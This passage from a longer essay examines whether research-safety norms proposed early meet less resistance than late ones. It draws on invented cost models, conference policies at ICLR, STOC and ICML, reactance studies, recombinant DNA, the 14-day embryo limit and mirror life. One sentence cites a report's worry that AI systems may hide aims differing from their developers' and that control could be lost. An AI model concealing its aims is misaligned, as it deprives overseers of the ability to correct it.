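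Parson limits the pattern to risks whose mechanism scientists already understand. Controls came more slowly, and with more conflict, when scientists discovered that something in wide use did unsuspected harm, as chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Some of the disagreement in such cases is sincere, and some comes from people with products to protect. Disagreement can persist even when the mechanism is well understood. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and Parson thinks opponents of controls fabricated most of the remaining controversy.

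He also says that losing first and winning later counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", so that nothing collapses suddenly or changes for good in the meantime. Parson describes an argument about fisheries by the ecologist Donald Ludwig and two colleagues. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely take, they argue, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, and the fleet takes too many. Researchers with a stake in an experiment may likewise favour optimistic readings of uncertain evidence about its safety.

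The case for waiting is strongest for harms that build up gradually and that people can reverse. The main objection is that some harms, such as the escape of an engineered pathogen from a laboratory, may leave no chance to try again with better norms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly argues that if AI progress is extremely fast and systems often hide aims that differ from their developers', waiting until the risk of losing control is clear may not leave enough time for the technical work of preventing it.

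People can also ask for more evidence as a way to stall. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to the tobacco debate around 1965 and the fossil fuel debate around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped delay regulation and protect industry. They still want evidence, and argue that the first AI rules should make risks easier to find and study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks policymakers to set up reporting by leading AI developers that would produce such evidence.

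Even people who are wary of early restrictions often want early preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, to limits on who can have the technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may later have to take harsher, less effective measures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers each risk separately. It concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, and it defers addressing some risks until more is known, partly because AI capabilities don't usually jump suddenly. But it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the potential harm is severe.

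### An invented comparison

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations trade off. Suppose 20 laboratories work in a new field, and their number doubles every year, reaching 320 after four years. Changing their practice now would take each laboratory one month, or 20 lab-months in total. In four years, each will have more software and data to convert, so the change will take three months each, or 960 lab-months. If the early norm proves mistaken, the wasted work, repeal and replacement will add 2,000 lab-months. Suppose also that the laboratories are sure to get the norm right if they wait.

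Let *p* be the chance that the early norm is mistaken. Acting now costs 20 + 2,000*p* lab-months on average, and waiting costs 960. With no harm in the meantime, waiting is cheaper when

20 + 2,000*p* > 960, which means *p* > 0.47.

Waiting therefore lowers costs only if the early norm has more than a 47 per cent chance of being a mistake. Most of the extra cost of waiting comes from growth in the number of laboratories, which rises sixteenfold while the cost to each only triples.

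The calculation assumes the field will eventually need some norm. If a mistaken norm is one the field never needed, laboratories that wait avoid the 960 lab-months in that case, and the threshold falls to about 32 per cent.

Harm during the delay raises the threshold. Let *H* be the average harm over the four years that a sound early norm would have prevented, converted into lab-months. If even a mistaken norm would have prevented that harm, perhaps because it was far too broad, waiting loses fewer lab-months only when *p* exceeds (940 + *H*) / 2,000. If a mistaken norm would have prevented none of it, as with the fungus norm that missed the spores, waiting adds harm only when the early norm would have been sound. The threshold is then (940 + *H*) / (2,000 + *H*), which rises more slowly.

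| Harm during the delay, in lab-months | Threshold if a mistaken norm still prevents the harm | Threshold if a mistaken norm prevents none of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 400 | 67% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 65% |
| 4,000 | Waiting is never cheaper | 82% |

Making a mistaken norm easier to correct can matter as much as the harm does. If a review date halves the lab time lost to a mistaken norm, to 1,000 lab-months, the threshold rises from 47 to 94 per cent even with no harm. That holds only if somebody carries out the review, because a forgotten trial period loses as much lab time as a permanent rule.

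## The case that cost, authorship and enforcement matter more than timing

Leo Szilard and Gregory Breit requested secrecy about nuclear fission at different times, but Breit also had better standing and asked authors to give up less. Someone who knew about these other differences but not the dates could still have guessed that Breit's request would be the one to succeed.

On a third view, most differences between how early and late proposals fare come from factors other than timing. Researchers react to what a norm would make them give up, who proposes it, whether a gatekeeper enforces it and whether anyone can revise it later. Early proposals may do badly because they often come from people with little authority, in fields where nobody can enforce a norm. The same proposals would do just as badly ten years later if nothing else had changed.

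### What a norm costs, and whom

In 2020, NeurIPS began to require a paragraph on social impact, which might take an author an afternoon to write. A company that withholds a model could lose its main product. Backlash depends less on a norm's total burden than on how that burden is distributed, because a norm that is trivial for most people can still be ruinous for a few.

The machine-learning conference ICLR set two limits for 2027. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 submissions, and an author may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. The first limit affects hardly anyone, since fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded it the year before. The organisers thought they could have defended a much lower number, but junior researchers can't always control which papers the head of their laboratory joins, and a tight cap on short notice might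 have hurt them. The second limit affects more people, because about a fifth of the papers submitted for 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40 per cent of those had authors who submitted several such papers. The organisers acknowledge that people feel strongly about the policy, both for and against.

*Emotional Responses Toward a New Research Policy Among Academics* describes a similar difference in burdens at a Chinese university. Of the seven academics studied, three disliked the policy and complained of more demanding requirements, three were largely indifferent because it hardly affected their research, and one welcomed it. Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, but timing is unlikely to explain why they disagreed, since they were all reacting to the same change.

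### Who proposes it

When an insider proposes a safety rule, colleagues can trust her to know what the work requires and can see that she will have to follow the rule herself. An outsider who proposes the same rule may seem to be taking control of a field without bearing the burden.

*Responsible Anticipation*, a commentary from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, calls self-regulation led by scientists the most effective way to correct the course of research. One of its examples is the Bermuda Principles, which require genome researchers to release DNA sequences within 24 hours of producing them. This proposal came late, since researchers had traditionally released data only after publication, and it asked them to give up a valuable head start, but it still became the norm in genomics.

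Self-regulation by insiders doesn't always succeed, though. GESDA cites counts of 167 self-regulatory statements on AI and 18 calls for moratoria on climate engineering, but it considers self-regulation less successful in both fields than in biomedicine. It attributes the difference to biomedicine's strict regulation and long tradition of professional ethics. AI researchers are therefore freer to disregard a statement by respected colleagues.

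Insiders can also write rules that suit themselves. ICLR's organisers concede that their limit on newcomers gives established researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships", adding their names to papers they did not work on so that the papers escape the limit.

### Who enforces it

A researcher may be willing to follow a norm only if her rivals follow it too. A gatekeeper can solve this problem by applying the rule to everyone and penalizing those who break it. For example, Maruccia (2026) reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, now bans authors for a year if their papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI text. They can appeal, but after a ban they must publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can post on arXiv again.

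Enforcement tends to change how people resist a norm as well as how much they resist. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI from reviewing and one that allowed limited use, or leave the choice to the organisers. According to argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, the organisers then hid watermarks in submissions to catch reviewers who fed the papers to an AI model. They flagged about 800 reviews that broke the ban and rejected some 500 papers by the reviewers responsible. Some people praised the organisers, but the blog calls the exercise absurd and predicts that reviewers will check for watermarks next year.

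Many of these reviewers had accepted the ban or said they could live with it, so asking people whether they agree is a poor test of whether they will comply. The blog's complaint is mostly about conference reviewing in general. Anyone counting hostile reactions would record it as backlash against the ban, although the blogger might object just as much to the permissive policy.

### Restrictions that people might still escape

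Enforcement may affect how people feel about a rule as well as whether they obey it. Psychologists have long had two conflicting accounts of how people respond to losing a freedom. People may rationalise the loss, persuading themselves that the restriction is good, or they may show reactance, valuing the freedom more because someone is taking it away. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that people rationalise restrictions they consider certain and react against those that might not take effect.

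In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law certain supported lower limits more (a regression coefficient of 0.26), and those who thought it only likely supported them less (−0.18, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). Among students who drove often, the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40. Students who seldom drove showed neither effect, which suggests that certainty matters mainly to people with something to lose.

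In the second study, 258 American adults read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Most also read about a planned ban, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain, those who read about an American ban said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than those who read about an Indian one did. When the ban was only likely, they said it mattered more, even if the stated chance of officials voting it down was "quite small" rather than "reasonable". The published statistics imply that this interaction between the ban's certainty and its location accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in attitudes, leaving aside the other effects in the design. That figure is imprecise because each of the eight groups had only about 32 people.

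Both experiments asked about laws that participants had only just read about. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, turned to real changes and compared attitudes just before and just after each took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes the three studies:

- San Franciscans who answered a survey after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began thought it less inconvenient, and less of a threat to people's rights, than those who answered the day before.
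- In a study of 248 Ontario smokers, those surveyed again after a ban on smoking in certain places remembered having smoked there less than they had originally reported. Those surveyed again before it began gave the same answer both times.
- In a nationally representative survey of 621 Americans, people were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes to Donald Trump in the week after his 2017 inauguration as in the preceding week and month. This was true even of people who had learned nothing new that changed their opinion of him.

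Laurin preregistered one of the three studies. People in all three already expected the change, so the results are about what happens when a rule takes effect, while the 2012 experiments are about how certain people are that it will.

Later work with much larger samples supports the same general idea, although it doesn't repeat Laurin's exact procedures. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) examines opposition to measures such as carbon taxes and vaccination mandates. Böhm's seminar abstract, *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, reports survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants. People were more negative about a policy before it began than afterwards, partly because they thought more about their own losses beforehand than about the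 benefits to society. Describing those benefits reduced the early resistance. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* notes that the work did not account for trust in government. Trust in the people who run a journal or conference could matter just as much.

If researchers behave like these drivers and voters, they will like a norm least while they are still debating it, because they might still defeat it. Objections during the debate would then overstate the resistance that will remain once the norm is in force. Debate also draws attention to what people stand to lose. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction.

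Differences in enforcement could distort any comparison of early and late norms. People proposing a norm in a young field usually have to ask for voluntary restraint, while an older field may have a conference that can announce a rule. The late norm might then meet less resistance because it looks certain to take effect, even if it makes no difference how settled the practice is.

Applying these findings to research calls for caution. A researcher may be able to avoid a rule by sending a paper elsewhere, whereas a driver can't easily leave the country to avoid a speed limit. People can also come to like a rule without following it. Laurin and colleagues suspect that some restrictions are too sudden or too abhorrent for anyone to rationalise. A community that skips the debate to avoid reactance also loses the chance to hear that the rule is bad.

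### Provisional norms and STOC's 2027 rules

It is unclear whether making a norm provisional reduces backlash. It ought to, because people who dislike the norm can expect another chance to change it. But Laurin and colleagues expect restrictions to provoke reactance when they are less than absolute, a category that includes restrictions that are temporary, hard to enforce or at risk of repeal. Their experiments varied only the chance that a law would pass. No participant read that a law would definitely apply for one year and then come up for review, so the studies don't show how people react to a rule that is certain but temporary.

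STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted rules of roughly this kind for its 2027 meeting. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers call the rules experiments and say they will use the results to improve later meetings.

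Their reason was that AI tools now let people write papers that make progress on important open problems they do not understand. The organisers feared that they would receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more would be mediocre, and that some speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own work. The two previous meetings had each drawn about 800 submissions. Submissions to two related conferences had just risen by 50 and 66 per cent, so the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if they did nothing.

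The cap is meant to limit the number of submissions. Naming authors makes them take responsibility for their papers. Making submissions public discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. The video is meant to show that at least one author understands the paper.

Naming authors reversed an existing rule, since STOC's 2026 *Call for Papers* provided for double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know one another's names. Videos were more familiar. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, writes that the conference had asked authors for them since 2020, originally because of COVID, and that making a good one takes about half a week. The new videos can be much plainer, and a recorded video call of 20 to 30 minutes is enough. But under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by the deadline counts as withdrawn, and reviewers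 may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Although the experiment is temporary, authors had to follow these rules to take part in 2027.

The organisers let authors ask for exceptions. In the later version of the rules, they also took over posting papers on arXiv, which the first version had required authors to do themselves.

STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice the number at each of the previous two meetings and slightly above the top of the forecast. That rules out a large boycott, but it is weak evidence that authors approve, because someone who resents making a video may still need a STOC paper to get a job. Nor does the count show that the cap failed, since there might have been even more papers without it. The clearest recorded disagreement came before the announcement, when the 99 members of the programme committee had what the organisers call "intense debates"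 and then voted. Debating the matter internally first may have spared the conference some public objections.

The organisers did not say what result would lead them to drop a rule. Supporters of the video requirement could therefore call it a success if talks improve and blame AI if they don't. An experiment could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### How timing could act through the other factors

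People who think timing matters can accept nearly all of this and reply that the four factors depend on timing. In the invented fungus field, withholding design files disrupts more work once other laboratories' software depends on them. By then, the senior researchers who might have proposed the norm will have built their careers on sharing files and may be less willing to do so. Rules also get harder to revise as they age.

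The power of gatekeepers changes too. It should grow as a field becomes established, since a new field may have no conference of its own, but rapid growth in the field can then reduce it. ICLR's organisers point out that a stable field can expect to have enough qualified reviewers, but one with many more newcomers than experts may not. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. A conference that can barely find reviewers will struggle to enforce any norm that requires them to read carefully.

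If timing works this way, the best time to introduce a norm may be when a field has a gatekeeper strong enough to enforce it but compliance is still fairly easy.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two explanations are easy to confuse. Suppose that, no matter when someone proposes a norm, 10 per cent of laboratories refuse it if it is easy to comply with and 40 per cent refuse it if it is burdensome. Suppose also that 20 per cent of early proposals are burdensome, compared with 80 per cent of late ones.

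| | Refusal of cheap norms | Refusal of costly norms | Share of proposals that are costly | Average refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early proposals | 10% | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Late proposals | 10% | 40% | 80% | 34% |

Late proposals meet about twice as much resistance as early ones on average, but timing makes no difference among norms of equal cost. The late proposals cost more, and the reason matters. If the same norm becomes more costly to adopt as a practice becomes routine, then waiting caused the extra resistance, and proposers should act early. If late proposers are just asking for more, then waiting didn't cause the extra resistance, and they could avoid it by asking for less.

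To separate these explanations, someone would have to track one norm, with its wording unchanged, as the practice it governs becomes routine, and record the burden of complying, the proposer, the enforcement and the scope for revision at each stage. The most useful cases would be those where the burden and how routine the practice is do not change together. Suppose that ten years into the fungus field a programmer writes a tool that removes the dangerous part of a design file and leaves the rest usable. Complying becomes easy again, although researchers still routinely share complete files. If the same people then propose the norm with the same enforcement and resistance drops to its early level, the burden explains the difference. If resistance stays high, how routine the practice is has some effect of its own, perhaps because researchers dislike hearing that what they have always done is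 wrong.

The comparison works only if someone measures the norm's cost in hours, money or lost publications before asking researchers what they think of it. People who already dislike a rule are likely to exaggerate its cost, which would make cost appear to explain their resistance even when it doesn't.

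## Do early limits meet less resistance? Recombinant DNA, embryo research and mirror life

If researchers resist a norm because of what they would have to give up, they should hardly resist a limit on something nobody can do yet. Biology has three cases for checking this. In 1974 a group of biologists asked for a pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments, about a year after the technique became practical. In 1984 a British committee proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos, before anyone could grow them for longer. And in 2024 a group of scientists asked their colleagues never to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Mirror life is probably a decade or more away.

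### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, before he asked other scientists to hold off on experiments, Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria, and other laboratories began asking for their materials.

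In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't naturally carry. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses, or other animal viruses, to DNA that bacteria could copy. They also urged caution about inserting animal DNA in general, but most other work could continue.

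The practice was far from routine, and the people asking for the pause had as much to lose from it as anyone. Berg later recalled that, despite some consternation, researchers everywhere observed the pause. It lasted about seven months.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. Many scientists now remember the meeting as a model of self-government, but Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, calls it "incredibly messy and human" in an interview for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He says that there were Nobel laureates on both sides and that the participants did not work seriously on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability and laboratory leaks.

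Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on bacterial genetics, feared that provisional advice would become rigid law. They were among the few who opposed the closing statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* recounts that the statement became the basis for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

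In June 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments and prohibited a few others. For many laboratories, this was the first time the norm caused more than a short delay. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again with an approved one. The following year Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find strict enough containment. Gilbert's rivals at the company Genentech built their insulin gene chemically, so the rules on human DNA did not apply to their work.

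The public dispute began at about the same time, but people outside the laboratories mostly wanted tighter rules. Harvard planned to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest containment level, and in 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on it. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, sided with the critics. The city council halted the more hazardous work for three months, later extended the halt, and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to study the question. The board recommended letting the research proceed with some precautions beyond the NIH's, and the council wrote that recommendation into law in February 1977. Biotechnology companies, including Biogen, later settled in the city anyway.

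Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Many biologists who had accepted the guidelines lobbied hard against the bills because a statute would be much harder to revise. They also had new evidence from specialists in infectious disease, who had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and from Cohen, who reported that cells could sometimes recombine DNA in a similar way on their own. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only minimal containment or were exempt.

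Scientists' resistance therefore grew as compliance became more expensive, which fits the view that resistance depends on cost. But the estimated danger fell over the same years, and that alone would have given honest people a reason to want looser rules. Watson also turned against the restrictions in early 1975, before most of the expense, because he had stopped believing in the danger.

### The 14-day limit on human embryos

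The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and the British government later asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. In 1984 the committee proposed allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979. Parliament made the 14-day limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it as law or guidance.

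A line of cells called the primitive streak appears around the fifteenth day and marks the future axis of the body. After that, an embryo can no longer normally split into twins, so some people think an individual begins then. Anne McLaren, an embryologist on the committee, argued for this marker. Warnock also thought a number was practical, because everybody can count to 14.

The 14-day limit did not constrain researchers at first, since they could not keep embryos alive much beyond a week. It also gave them the permission they wanted. Three members of Warnock's committee opposed all research on embryos, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned it, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists then helped to found a campaign group, Progress, to defend regulated research. Most of the early backlash thus came from people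 who thought 14 days far too generous, and a researcher who disliked the limit had good reason to keep quiet.

In May 2016 two teams, one at Rockefeller University in New York and one at the University of Cambridge, reported that they had kept human embryos developing for 12 to 13 days. Both ended their experiments before the 14-day limit. That same week, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that it was time to revisit the limit. It had met almost no objection for more than thirty years, while researchers were unable to keep embryos developing long enough to reach it.

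The objection was fairly mild, though. Hyun and his colleagues asked whether 14 days was still the right limit, without arguing that researchers should be free to grow embryos for as long as they liked. The Rockefeller team's restraint is also notable because no US federal statute set a 14-day limit. The team may have followed the norm out of conviction, or because journals and its university would have expected it to.

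In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited activities. It called for public discussion in each country, and said that special oversight bodies could consider individual proposals where the law allowed the work and the public broadly supported it. In late 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the British regulator, backed an extension to 28 days, but only Parliament can change the legal limit, which is still 14 days.

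The ISSCR's 2025 update mainly addressed the newer practice of growing embryo models from stem cells. The original limit did not cover these models, which let researchers study some later stages of development without using an embryo. The society asked for oversight and a defined end point for the models, and ruled out growing them to viability. The models should make the 14-day limit easier to follow, but they also raise the question of how closely a model can resemble an embryo before the same limit ought to apply.

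### Mirror life, from curiosity to alarm

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In 1992, after chemists reported the first mirror-image protein, others at Purdue University warned in *Science* that a whole mirror organism would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

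Hardly anyone took up the warning. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that the argument was almost purely theoretical twenty years ago. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and funders in China and Europe supported related work. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers no doubters at the workshop that led to the American project. No immunologists attended. DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, quotes Glass's estimate of 80 or 90 attendees, whereas Ornes puts the number at about 30.

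A different group raised the alarm. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist funded by Open Philanthropy, began reading about mirror life as a possible biosecurity problem. In February 2022 he described his worries to Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman went to ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By early 2024 they had assembled a larger group to try to disprove that mirror cells would threaten humanity. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant.

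They failed to disprove it, and 38 scientists published the result in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) reason that a mirror bacterium could feed itself, because many bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The immune systems of people, animals and plants depend on molecules that fit together by shape, so they might fail to detect it. Engineers could make it dependent on a substance found only in laboratories, but once it existed, someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily.

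The group proposed that nobody should do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders should refuse to pay for it. It also wanted to prevent the creation of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, which are precursors to mirror bacteria. It recommended no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for drugs or research, and it said that most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. The group was open to revising all these recommendations if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe.

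The response was quick for a proposal of this kind. In February 2025, participants at a meeting at Asilomar marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference drafted a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The organisers published any statement that 10 per cent of attendees endorsed, so publication alone is weak evidence of support, but nearly 100 people signed this one. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

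UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee then recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not support work leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, urged governments to agree on red lines well before anyone could cross them. In July the U.S. government classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

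It is easier to get researchers to agree to avoid something than to get a rule against it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium, even on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror life. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe has discussed the risk with funders, officials and scientists. Many of them thought it was too early to act, and she asked them what would show that it no longer was.

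### Ting Zhu's case against a broad moratorium

The laboratory of Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, took nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in cells that assembles proteins. Zhu expects that even a finished version would make only short proteins. A living mirror bacterium would also need hundreds or thousands of other components, all of which would have to fold and fit together correctly. Scientists have not yet characterised some of these components even in their ordinary form.

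Zhu argues that biologists should therefore treat work on mirror molecules separately from the creation of mirror organisms. Stopping the molecular work to prevent mirror organisms would sacrifice real benefits. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and tend to provoke weaker immune reactions, so researchers are developing dozens of them as possible drugs, and a mirror ribosome could speed up the search. Zhu compares a broad moratorium to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. He adds that if dangers this remote justified halting basic research, they would also justify halting much of chemistry, physics and computer science.

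Zhu and more than a dozen other investigators are drafting voluntary commitments against creating dangerous molecules or organisms of either handedness. He also proposes that governments reconsider the rules when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. They would still have time to act then, because a mirror version would be much harder to make.

Zhu is partly arguing against a position that the 38 scientists did not take, since they explicitly exempted most work on mirror molecules. His comparison with alternating current fits mirror ribosomes better than mirror bacteria, because few people see much use for a mirror bacterium that mirror molecules couldn't serve. His other example, a ban on cloning genes long before anyone made insulin that way, is closer to what happened in 1974, when biologists deferred some gene-splicing experiments. Genentech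 still produced human insulin in bacteria four years later. But that pause was narrow and lasted months, so it offers little reassurance about a broad pause with no end date.

Zhu's checkpoint is harder to assess. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists who co-hosted a meeting on the subject in Singapore that September, does not count SpudCell as alive, so Zhu could fairly say that nobody has reached his checkpoint. Still, SpudCell appeared within a year of his proposing it. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might create mirror life itself in ten to thirty years, the same range that the 38 scientists gave.

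People who want a wider margin also worry about who will use the published methods. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a physical scientist at RAND points out that nobody who wants to cause a catastrophe could do all the foundational research alone. Legitimate laboratories would have to do most of it first, and they can decline to. He accepts that a margin wide enough to stop such people might mean giving up some useful science.

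### David Perrin's doubts about the danger

Zhu objects mainly that mirror bacteria are still a long way off. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that they would be so dangerous even if they existed. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he thought the *Science* article exaggerated the risk compared with the more measured technical report, and said too little about how the immune system and existing drugs might cope.

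Perrin gave more detail in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, so they should work on mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than the drug-resistant germs that already evolve or jump from animals to people.

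Other scientists have added to these doubts. Glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, occur in varying handedness, and immune systems recognise them. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. He told Ornes that mirror life was about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. The technical report acknowledges that some immune defences are less sensitive to handedness and might respond to mirror bacteria.

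Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first shared much of Perrin's view. The immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he did not see why a mirrored one should matter. He changed his mind when he considered that cells must detect the invader and take hold of it before the body can make antibodies, and that they do both with chiral molecules. Adamala and colleagues also cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that the immune system displays, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Those results and Perrin's animal studies can both be right, since a short peptide attached to something else may behave differently from a large protein.

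Ireland reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Mirror antibiotics might, but the Singapore hosts expect them to be much less effective in a patient whose immune system isn't helping. Even if Perrin is right about medicine, nobody can give antibiotics to every wild plant and animal, as Adamala and colleagues point out. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was completely certain mirror bacteria would resist ordinary viruses, which are among the main things that kill bacteria in nature.

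The German Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the group's analysis and supported its key findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which makes a simple error less likely. The main uncertainty remains, because nobody can watch a mirror bacterium spread without making one. Perrin's evidence is stronger on whether people would be defenceless than on whether an ecosystem would be. Because the harm might be irreversible and mirror bacteria have few obvious uses, his doubts seem a better reason to run more experiments on mirror molecules than to build the organism to find out.

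### The mirror ribosome

James Smith leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that the concerned scientists helped to found. He told Ornes that he thinks nobody now believes anyone should make mirror life, given the available evidence. Smith has an interest in finding agreement, but even Zhu wants to prevent dangerous organisms. The consensus weakens quickly for research a few steps short of making mirror life.

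Adamala would set the limit at the mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would need to make its own proteins. She thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward once someone had built the ribosome. Zhu, who has spent about a decade trying to build one, thinks a large gap would remain. Fady would rather nobody built one, but told Ireland that he could accept a mirror ribosome used outside cells to manufacture drugs, provided that nobody then put it into a cell.

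The 2024 *Science* article did not settle this, because it named whole genomes and sets of proteins but not ribosomes. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), two of whom also signed that article, think the ban was strong but incomplete. Readers might take it to allow everything short of the final, almost trivial step, or to forbid anything that could ever help make a mirror bacterium. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, they suggest five places where the field could stop and reassess. The earliest is building an ordinary ribosome from scratch, and stopping there would block a lot of harmless biology. The latest is making sure that any mirror bacterium can live only under tightly controlled conditions. They warn against an even later line that would let scientists make a fully capable mirror bacterium and forbid only its release, because little would then stop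 a rogue or careless person from releasing it.

They think building a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, partly because nobody could build one without realising it. A later limit, such as a ban on enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane, would be just as clear. But by then scientists or companies might already have invested in going further, and this entrenchment would make them harder to stop.

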